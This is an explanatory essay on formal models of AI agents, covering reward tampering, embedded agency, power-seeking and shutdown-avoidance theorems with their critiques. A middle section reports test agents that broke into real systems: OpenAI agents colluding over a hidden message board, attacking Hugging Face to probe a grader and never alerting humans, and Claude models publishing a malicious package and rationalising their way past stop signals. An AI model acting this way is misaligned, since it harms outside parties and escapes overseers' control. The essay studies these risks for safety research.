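Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a model with few actions. Herdsmen share a pasture, and each decides whether to add another animal. The owner gets the whole gain, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. If there are ten herdsmen and an extra animal earns 1 but does damage worth 2, its owner gains 1 and loses only 0.2. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin proposed private ownership or coercion that people agree to, but the herdsmen in the model can't bring about either because they can't talk,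 watch one another or punish anyone.

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), each of eight players acted once per round by dividing their tokens between a private investment, which paid 5 per token, and a shared resource. If the group put X tokens into the resource, it paid 23X − 0.25X² in total, and each player got a share in proportion to the tokens they had put in. The group therefore gained 18X − 0.25X² over investing those tokens privately, with a maximum gain of 324 at X = 36. But if each player chooses the best response to the others, they all put in 8 tokens, for a total of 64 and a gain of only 128, about 40% of the maximum.

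These were the average gains when each player had 25 tokens per round:

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Only invest | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Punish, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and punish | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and adopt their own system of punishment | 93% | 90% |

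After seeing what each player had invested, a player could punish another by paying a fee to impose a larger fine. Without communication, players spent so much on punishment that they ended up worse off than players who had no punishment. The last row covers only a few groups, and they had chosen to have punishment, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Hardin's model lacked actions that turned out to matter, but adding them would not have been enough to predict these results under the standard assumption that players care only about their own money. If all such players know that the game must end, their promises are worthless, and no one has a reason to pay to punish others in the last round. By backward induction, as in the centipede game, the same is true of every earlier round, so the predicted gain is still about 40%.

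### What the agent cannot touch

The definition of an MDP fixes the rewards, the transition probabilities and the list of actions, so the agent cannot change them. The agent also sees the state correctly, and its program keeps running whatever happens in the environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook says that the calculation of the reward must be beyond the agent's control because it defines the task.

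This is harmless for a chess program, since no legal move changes the rules of chess. But a coding agent's grader is a program on a computer, the agent may be able to edit the files its observations come from, and someone can change its permissions. Abel and colleagues list the boundary between agent and environment among the questions that researchers still struggle to study in a general way.

An agent can surprise its designers without crossing this boundary. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly. As DeepMind (2020) explains, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, to help it learn. These rewards changed the optimal policy, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

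A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose finishing takes 20 steps and earns 10, while circling earns 1 every four steps indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3, and circling is worth about 24.6. DeepMind notes that extra rewards like these can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based". Potential-based rewards assign each state a number Φ(s), such as a measure of progress along the track, and moving from s to s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over n steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is never negative, a boat that returns to where it started therefore gains nothing from the extra rewards.

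The boat did not change the scoring program, so anyone who solved a model of the game's rules and actual rewards would have predicted the circling. When an agent can change how its reward is calculated, solving a model of the game alone is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) puts the reward function inside the environment, where the agent's actions can affect it. The paper distinguishes between changing the function itself and corrupting its inputs.

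In one of their examples, an agent gets rewards for bringing diamonds to a goal area, but it can also reach a switch that makes rocks count instead. Suppose a diamond takes ten steps to deliver, a rock takes two, and the switch is three steps away. In 30 steps the agent can deliver three diamonds, or flip the switch and deliver 13 rocks. If θₖ is the setting of the reward function at step k, an ordinary agent maximizes

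Σₖ γ^(k−1) R(sₖ; θₖ)

and flips the switch. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that judges the whole future by its present reward function:

Σₖ γ^(k−1) R(sₖ; θ₁)

The 13 rocks are worth nothing to this agent, so it collects diamonds. However, one version of the agent has a reason to protect its current reward function even from its designers, because a later change would make it act against its current goals. Another version lacks this reason because it ignores how later changes would affect its own behavior.

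These results are about agents whose designers choose a planning rule for them. Developers of language-model agents reinforce whatever behavior scores well in training instead of choosing a planning rule, so they may have reinforced tampering if it scored well.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats the agent as part of its environment. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees a screen and presses buttons. He can hold a complete model of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can damage his brain. Emmy is smaller than her world, so her model of it can't be exact. She has to reason about herself as part of that world, and her own parts can break or work against her. A real software agent is in Emmy's position, while an MDP describes Alexei's. The paper mostly sets out unsolved problems, and we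 can't infer from them how often a real agent will interfere with its own restrictions.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In 2026 several companies found that agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into real systems outside the tests. The largest known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence about the agents' reasoning comes mainly from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organization METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

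OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. The designers roughly assumed that each agent would work alone on one task and could not reach anything outside its environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no internet access in many of the relevant environments and no tool for contacting one another, but they could install software from a shared internal service.

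That service was in effect part of every agent's environment, and agents could use it to leave messages and reach the internet. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Like Hardin, the designers had left talking off the list of actions. By talking to each other, the agents divided up work, appointed coordinators and managed their shared infrastructure with words such as HOLD and VETO. Talking also helped them cheat on a test and attack a company, whereas it had helped the players in Ostrom's experiments look after a resource.

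The designers also assumed that the tasks could be solved. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents had budgets that lasted for days, so they had time for large projects after the intended route failed.

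The agents had a false model of the environment too. They had found an unintended way to work out the flags within hours. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their records to see how they got the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. A modeler who knew only the actual reward would have predicted that they would submit the flags and stop. Predicting the attack required knowing what the agents believed about the reward.

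METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI instead describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver, though it also reports that many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the grader. Most agents apparently had both motives. This matters for prevention because telling agents exactly how they will be graded might remove their reason to study the grader, but not their reason to look for solutions. METR's counts come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check the counts carefully. The same model was also running about 5% of the agents involved.

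Wanting a higher score does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left, who had less to lose. Other volunteers believed a grader would reject them anyway because they had already seen the flag, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own task, and many wrote of wanting to help their "peers". OpenAI thinks the agents began communicating without authorization because they generalized from training in which they were supposed to work together.

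Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. Some declined to take part, and others vetoed particular steps, such as emailing the owner of a dataset. Still, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. In the transcripts METR searched, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

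### Four Claude incidents

Anthropic describes four other incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outside partner had built all the tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Each agent worked alone, and its false picture of the environment came partly from its instructions.

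| Model | What it took the outside systems for | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | It realized that its target was real and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

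In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated, but in September it withdrew this explanation as too strong. It now attributes the behavior to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts at concealment.

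The evidence for bias in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Researchers showed each result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

A standard POMDP agent would have drawn a different conclusion than Mythos 5 did. At one point in the transcript, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. If a POMDP agent started at 5% and saw ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, its odds would rise from 1:19 to 1,024:19, or about 98%. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was proceeding despite the risk, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%.

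The researchers also replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes, much like the earlier test for merged states. When they gave Opus 4.7 more evidence that the company was real, it still acted against the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. To predict Opus 4.7's behavior, a model would therefore need separate states for authorized and unauthorized targets, but the distinction between real and simulated targets might matter much less.

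A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A single state for "has been told the limits of the task" would treat these two situations as the same.

In the Opus 4.6 incident, a missing action made things worse. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times. The designers' model of the environment included a way to stop that the real environment lacked.

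### How much formal work foresaw

Formal work had already described the general type of some of these events. ExploitGym agents tried to interfere with the grading process and to falsify the records they thought it would read. These actions closely match the two kinds of tampering that Everitt and colleagues distinguish. Restrictions that an agent can reach are also central to embedded agency, and Kovarik and colleagues include them among their conditions for a useful model. OpenAI traces the behavior back to the boat race, which it describes as an early case of reward hacking.

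But the work on reward tampering considers a single agent that knows how its reward depends on its actions. It gave no reason to expect particulars such as hundreds of agents with different tasks helping one another to their own disadvantage, or attacking another company because of a check that did not exist. It fits the Claude incidents even less well, since those models were looking for the flag in the wrong place and explaining away the signs that they should stop, not trying to change how anyone graded them.

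Correctly predicting the general type of behavior is also weak evidence for the theory. The prediction that "an agent may interfere with whatever restricts it" fits almost any escape from a test, and a security engineer with no knowledge of MDPs would also expect capable attackers to look for a way out. The formal work is more useful as a list of assumptions to check, such as whether the agent can reach its grader or affect other agents.

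Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the incidents either. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real, and that could not be solved within its limits.

OpenAI's own records provided the best basis for forecasting the OpenAI incident. Agents had begun leaving one another messages during training in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access. The people responding to a security problem with the shared service in early July did not realize how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by July 8.

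A simple calculation would have shown the danger of assuming that agents are isolated. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to communicate, a model of one agent in one sandbox would have put the risk at 0.01%. With 20,000 agents whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 86%, and on a shared service the others can then find its messages.

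## From most reward functions to one agent: the power-seeking theorems

The models so far have mostly given the agent one particular goal. Nobody knows what a future agent will want, so some researchers ask what agents would do under most possible goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others argued informally that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep itself running and gather resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into theorems about MDPs.

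### Visits and power

The theorems keep the states, actions and transitions of an MDP fixed and let the rewards vary. Each reward depends only on the state the agent is in, so a policy matters only through how often it leads to each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a discounted visit distribution, a list with one entry per state. The entry for a state x, under a policy that starts in s, is

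f(x) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability of being in x at step t)

The sum starts at t = 0, so the starting state counts. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent starts in one state, passes through a second and stays in a third forever. Its visit distribution has 1 for the first state, 0.9 for the second and 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 for the third. The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that state. An optimal agent picks the visit distribution with the highest value.

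An agent that can choose from more visit distributions can do well under more reward functions. The paper defines the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V∗(s) − R(s) ]

where E is the average over a range of reward functions R, and V∗ is the optimal value under each. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, power does too. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and need not involve control over people.

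### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The paper's main example has eight states. From the start state, the agent can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of the further states indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. The shutdown state leads only to itself.

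Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The first row below gives the power of a state the agent can stay in. The second gives the share of reward functions under which a patient agent, one that cares only about its long-run average reward, goes to each place.

| | Shutdown | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, with γ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
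| Best place for a patient agent | 23.5% | 29.4% | 47.1% |

After shutdown, the agent gets the shutdown state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. In the right room it can pick the better of two states, whose reward averages 2/3. The left room's average is in between because the agent can visit that room's second state only every other step.

These figures depend on how we choose the rewards. The shutdown state would have the most power if it were the only state that ever had a reward. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a definition of "most reward functions" that does not rely on one distribution of rewards.

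### Counting permutations

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by reassigning its rewards among the states. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with going left, if every orbit has at least as many members for which going right is optimal as members for which going left is optimal.

The proof for the two rooms swaps the left room's rewards with the right room's, state by state. If left was strictly better before the swap, right is strictly better afterwards, because the right room now offers everything the left room did before, and the left room offers no more than the right room did before. Each reward function that favors left therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favors right, so the reward functions favoring left never outnumber those favoring right.

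Left and right can tie, however. Eight reward functions give 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven. If γ is below 1, three of them favor left, three favor right, one favors shutdown, and the one that rewards the starting state favors nothing. "Most" therefore allows an even split within a family of goals. The paper also proves that in some orbits strictly more reward functions favor right than left, because the right room has an extra option that is sometimes uniquely best.

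The first main theorem generalizes this argument to any discount factor. Suppose the visit distributions available after one action include a relabeled copy of those available after another, and the agent can reach the two regions only through those actions. The action with more options is then optimal for most reward functions. A companion result is that a state with more options in this sense has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most distributions of rewards. These conditions are hard to meet because the copy has to match at every step.

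The second theorem, which Turner and colleagues call their main result, applies only to patient agents. For them, only the share of time they spend in each state in the long run matters, and each possible set of shares is an ending. Suppose one set of endings contains a relabeled copy of another, and the two sets have no states in common with any other ending worth choosing. Then for most reward functions, the best ending is in the larger set. So for any given state, most reward functions do not make it best to end up there if there are other states to stay in. An agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so most patient optimal agents avoid entering it.

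Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, replacing the usual score with arbitrary rewards. If the player runs into a ghost now, the game ends on one particular screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. But many of these are also "game over" screens, so the theorem gives stronger support for avoiding immediate death than for avoiding death altogether.

The theorem does not predict whether the agent will resist in the stop-control example. The task can end only in *finished* or *stopped*, so a patient agent that has received a stop request can reach one ending by resisting and one by complying. The agent in that example resisted because of its particular reward, not because most rewards favor resisting.

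### Randomness, cycles and reversible actions

Critics pointed out that the conditions exclude many ordinary environments. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random. A player who stays alive can then choose only a probabilistic mixture of final screens, while a player who runs into the ghost still gets one certain screen. Relabeling the screens cannot turn a certain outcome into a mixture, so the theorems do not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to satisfy.

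However, the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the tendency may hold even where they aren't met. In the following example, randomness weakens the tendency but doesn't reverse it. Suppose a patient agent can shut down or take one of two other actions, each of which always leads to its own ending. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for a third of reward functions. If each of the other actions instead leads to a coin flip between two endings, shutdown is best for 38%. If each leads to a lottery over very many endings, both are worth about 1/2, and shutdown is best for nearly half.

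Another objection concerned environments in which the agent can wait. In one example, a car is on a one-way street with five places, the last of which is shutdown, and the driver can stay or move on. For a patient driver with random rewards, power falls from 5/6 at the first place to 1/2 at the last. But the best place is equally likely to be any of the five, so the driver leaves the first place, and gives up power, under four fifths of reward functions. Turner replied that the theorem does not cover this choice, because an agent that waits can still reach every ending it could reach by moving on. The theorem does imply that most drivers avoid ending up in the last place, and four fifths of them do.

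Both points are correct. Optimal agents can tend to avoid shutdown without tending to choose the action that leads to the most power. Turner and colleagues prove this themselves with a small environment in which the route to more power is a detour and is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Reversible actions barely affect a patient agent's power. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in power by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. A coding agent therefore loses almost no power by giving up a permission it can restore one turn later. The theorems are most informative about choices the agent cannot undo, such as a permanent shutdown.

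### Agents that do not optimize

Real agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker condition. Their agent has an adjustable setting θ, such as a reward function used in training. The procedure that produces its behavior is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some permutation turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. If there are n such permutations, and no two of them turn settings that favor A into the same setting, then every orbit (the set of settings that permutations can produce from a given setting) contains at least n times as many settings that favor B as favor A.

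In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders and a fruit does in the other four, so n is 2. The same count holds for some procedures that do not maximize anything. But the theorem does not apply to a procedure that chooses death at every setting, because that procedure is not retargetable.

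The paper also considers the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms and collects items. Suppose training rewards the agent for the items it holds at the end. An agent that can explore four rooms stays in the first room if a key is worth more than a sword, and leaves if the rewards are swapped. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never manages to leave the first room, whatever the rewards, so nobody can retarget it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that advanced agents will therefore tend to seek power.

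This is an advance because it shows that the count doesn't require perfect planning. But it also makes the theorem depend on whether the training method is retargetable, which is an empirical question. A method can be highly retargetable across tasks without being retargetable in its response to a stop request. For example, developers might change an agent's task from fixing bugs to writing documentation and find that it accepts stop requests just as readily. Krakovna and Kramár have since proposed a version of the theorem for trained agents, which is relevant to how training shapes goals.

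### Dividing the shutdown state

The counts also depend on how the modeler divides outcomes into states. Suppose a patient agent can end up in any of four states, shutdown and three others, with independent random rewards. Each is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best for 1/4 of reward functions. If the agent can shut down with any of nine different messages in its log, the modeler could instead give each version of shutdown its own state. Shutdown states would then make up nine of the 12 end states, and some form of shutdown would be best for 9/12 of reward functions. The prediction would change from "most agents avoid shutdown" to "most agents seek shutdown" for the same machine.

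The modeler may also think that the agent has no control over which message appears. In that case the result is different again:

| How the model represents shutdown | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One state | 25% |
| Nine states with independent rewards, and the agent chooses | 75% |
| Nine states with independent rewards, and chance chooses | 14% |
| Nine states that always have the same reward | 25% |

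In the third row, shutdown is worth the average of nine rewards. This average is usually close to 1/2, so it rarely exceeds the highest of three other rewards.

This resembles the red and blue buses, where listing one option twice raised its predicted share. It also shows a limit of the theory of merging states, because a merger can be exact for the agent we care about and still change the result for "most" agents. If an agent's rewards don't depend on the log message, the nine states are bisimilar, and merging them is harmless. But when rewards are random, each state gets its own, so the nine states are bisimilar under almost none of the reward functions in the count.

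*MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes a related objection from a forum user called ofer. The objection is that if the state includes an unread blog in which a student records every action, each history gets its own state and all states have equal power. Turner answers in *MDPs are not subjective*, another version of the same post, that the formats of the agent's observations and actions, together with how the environment works, determine the MDP, so the modeler can't choose the states at will. If somebody claims that Pac-Man's death is an enormous number of different states, we can check the format and find that it is not. Turner accepts that if rewards could distinguish that many kinds of death, optimal policies would tend to die.

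The reply works for Pac-Man, whose observations are game screens, but it is less helpful for a language-model agent, whose observations are text. Such an agent can distinguish an enormous number of final log messages and can often choose among them, so its input format would justify the 75% row. Few people would conclude from this that coding agents want to be shut down so that they can choose a final log message. The agent probably doesn't care about these differences, even though it can perceive them. But that is a claim about the agent's goals, which we can't infer from its input format.

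Suppose a share q of possible goals treat the nine messages as independently valuable and the rest treat them as equivalent. Shutdown is then best for 1/4 + q/2 of all goals, so the theorem's original conclusion holds if q is below 1/2 and reverses if q is above 1/2. We therefore need to know both whether a difference between states is real and what share of the goals an agent might have would respond to it.

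### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives this problem a general form. In the two-room example, this means replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent there can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of either room, the first theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

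Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem then face a dilemma. If they accept the conclusion, the danger is easy to remove, because developers can give agents a Dreamland and most will go there. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them about equally, they give up the method of counting states, which was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

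The second reply is better, and I think Thorstad is right that it requires conceding that the number of states proves little by itself. That doesn't mean agents will accept shutdown. Someone can still argue that most agents will care about things they can affect only while they are running, such as whether the code works or the customer pays, and hardly at all about what happens in Dreamland. This is plausible for agents trained to complete tasks. But it is an assumption about goals, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown now depends mostly on that assumption, although it seemed to depend on the number of states.

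### Two further objections

Thorstad also objects that arguments about catastrophe depend on a different premise from the one the theorem supports. They depend on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This is a stronger claim than that power would help most agents, or that most would pursue some power. For instance, money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too.

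The theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they present this as an extrapolation and have no theorem about other agents. One objection is that an agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power in the paper's sense. This objection doesn't dispute the mathematics and is hard to answer with the mathematics alone. It matters much less to an operator who only wants to know whether an agent will accept a stop request, because the operator is concerned with resistance to shutdown itself.

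The other objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by permuting its goals. Thorstad imagines an agent in the two-room environment that gives shutdown a reward of 3, the two further states of the left room 2 each, those of the right room 1 each, and everything else 0. This agent shuts down. If we reassign its rewards in every possible way, shutdown is the single best ending for a patient agent in only about 19% of cases. But the agent acts on the rewards it has, so the other 81% of reassignments are relevant only if training could easily have produced them.

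Thorstad compares this with someone who helps an old lady across the street. The person could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most permutations of their values favor one of those crimes. It does not follow that they only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, or that adding more possible crimes makes one more likely. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls a related problem designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose an agent's goals, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find.

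The objection to permutations succeeds when the theorem is used as a forecast. Thorstad's argument that capable agents will probably learn acceptable values is weaker. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence looking for a cure for cancer, refused to give everyone tumors for research. This shows that the model recognizes the right answer, but an agent can recognize the right answer without acting on it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognized that the attack was outside their task, and most of those on the message board still took part.

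### A shorter list of convergent goals

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from the same ignorance about goals but reaches narrower conclusions. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks whether Sia, if rational, is more likely to choose a given act than if she picked at random from the available acts. Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes survival, keeping one's goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. Gallow confirms only the tendency to keep one's goals, and adds biases toward choices that leave less to chance and choices that allow more choices later.

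Survival is not on the list because a random agent values it only for the choices it brings. If staying on leads to one fixed outcome and shutdown to another, random desires favor each half the time. If staying on lets the agent choose among three outcomes later, random desires favor it three quarters of the time, as in the example with four end states. The coin-flip example shows the bias against chance, since shutdown became more attractive when the alternatives became less certain. These biases can conflict when a plan to gain power opens up more choices but is also riskier, and in a draft of the paper Gallow admits to having no idea which bias is stronger.

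Gallow also distinguishes what is useful from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to get it, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop new technology first. Even the item that Gallow confirms, goal preservation, is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

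### When power predicts choices

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) offers a partial defense. Tarsney replaces MDPs with decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events occur, and the process ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. A random agent has a utility function drawn from a distribution that favors no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and almost never yields one that rates all outcomes equally.

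One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney proves results for four versions of this idea:

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice between the two positions |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other does, and more | More likely to choose it |
| More in every direction, so that any lottery in the other can be improved for any goal | Almost certain to choose it |
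| A relabeled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| More in every direction than a relabeled copy | More likely to choose it |

The first two versions need no relabeling, so they avoid some of the problems with permutations. Survival often fits the first version. If an agent that stays on can get the same lottery as one that is shut down by doing nothing, then staying on removes no options. That equivalence is an idealization, because an operator may react differently to an idle agent than to one that is off. Real choices also usually open some options and close others, in which case neither position's options include all of the other's.

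Tarsney proves that no definition of power can fill all these gaps without more information about goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome of its choice and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, and each of the others has a probability of 1/12. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position because it can rule out the outcome it dislikes, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position because it can make that outcome more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 0.25 rather than 0.11. Which position more agents prefer therefore depends on how many agents of each kind there are.

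The gaps matter less when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose the utilities of ten outcomes are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. On average, an equal lottery over them is worth 0.50 and a free choice among them is worth 0.91. An agent with these average values would give up the lottery for a free choice even if doing so carried up to a 45% risk of a worthless outcome. If its present situation were worth 0.90, it would accept a risk of only 1%. Tarsney likewise expects power to be tempting unless the agent's prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has large downsides. In a world of many competing agents, where none can get close to absolute power, we could predict much less from convergence.

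Tarsney does not defend the assumption that real agents' goals are anything like random, and does not claim to have shown that one agent's gain in power is another's loss. For example, everyone in a group ordering pizza can have absolute power over the toppings if each would give way to any of the others. Power involves conflict when agents want different things and will not give way.

### Which claims the theorems support

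Of the four kinds of claim, the theorems support claims about tendency, but only relative to a stated way of counting goals. They add little to the claim that an agent can resist shutdown, since one reward function is enough to show that. They do not support claims about how often real agents resist, because a count of permutations gives a frequency only if training is equally likely to produce each one. Their support is weakest for claims about interventions such as adding a Dreamland, because the predicted effect depends entirely on whether agents care which dream they have.

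A premise about the goals of trained agents could support a stronger conclusion. If a share m of trained agents have goals as random as in the example with four end states, and the rest always accept shutdown, then the share that avoids shutdown is 0.75m, which is a majority only if m is above two thirds. At m = 1% it would be 0.75%, which is far too small to be a general tendency but could still be serious for a company that runs thousands of agents. As Tarsney notes, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, so an assessment of risk doesn't depend on whether most agents would seek power.

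To predict whether a particular agent will resist being stopped, it is more useful to know how much its goals depend on outcomes it can affect only while running, compared with how much it cares about complying. In the stop-control example, doubling the range of possible rewards for complying halved the share of agents that resisted. The right range depends on how training affects an agent's goals, which we can't determine from a theorem about permutations. Developers can gather evidence about it by sending agents stop requests in varied situations.

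## From the reward function to the trained agent

Most of the results so far concern agents that choose optimally for some reward function. Applying them to a trained agent requires the assumption that training on a reward produces a policy close to optimal for that reward. Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. The best-known argument against the assumption is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which starts from what a training algorithm does with the reward.

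### What reward does during training

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action a in state s and gets a total reward R. The algorithm then changes the agent's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, α sets the size of the change, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward only determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces whatever produced the action. An agent can learn to score well this way without representing or wanting the reward.

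The algorithm also cannot reinforce an action the agent never takes. Suppose a new agent in the stop-control example works normally, except that it disables the control at one in 10,000 stop requests. A request arrives in about a third of tasks, so 1,000 training tasks contain about 333 requests, and the chance that the agent disables the control even once is about 3%. In the other 97% of training runs, the agent never receives the higher reward for disabling the control, so the trained policy probably still complies with stop requests even though the optimal policy resists shutdown.

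Turner's argument shows that an agent trained on a reward need not pursue it. Some agents still might, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular agent does.

### The coin agent and KataGo

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but running right had earned as much reward as seeking the coin.

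The Go program KataGo failed differently. Its training rewarded it for winning, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not recognize the danger until it is too late.

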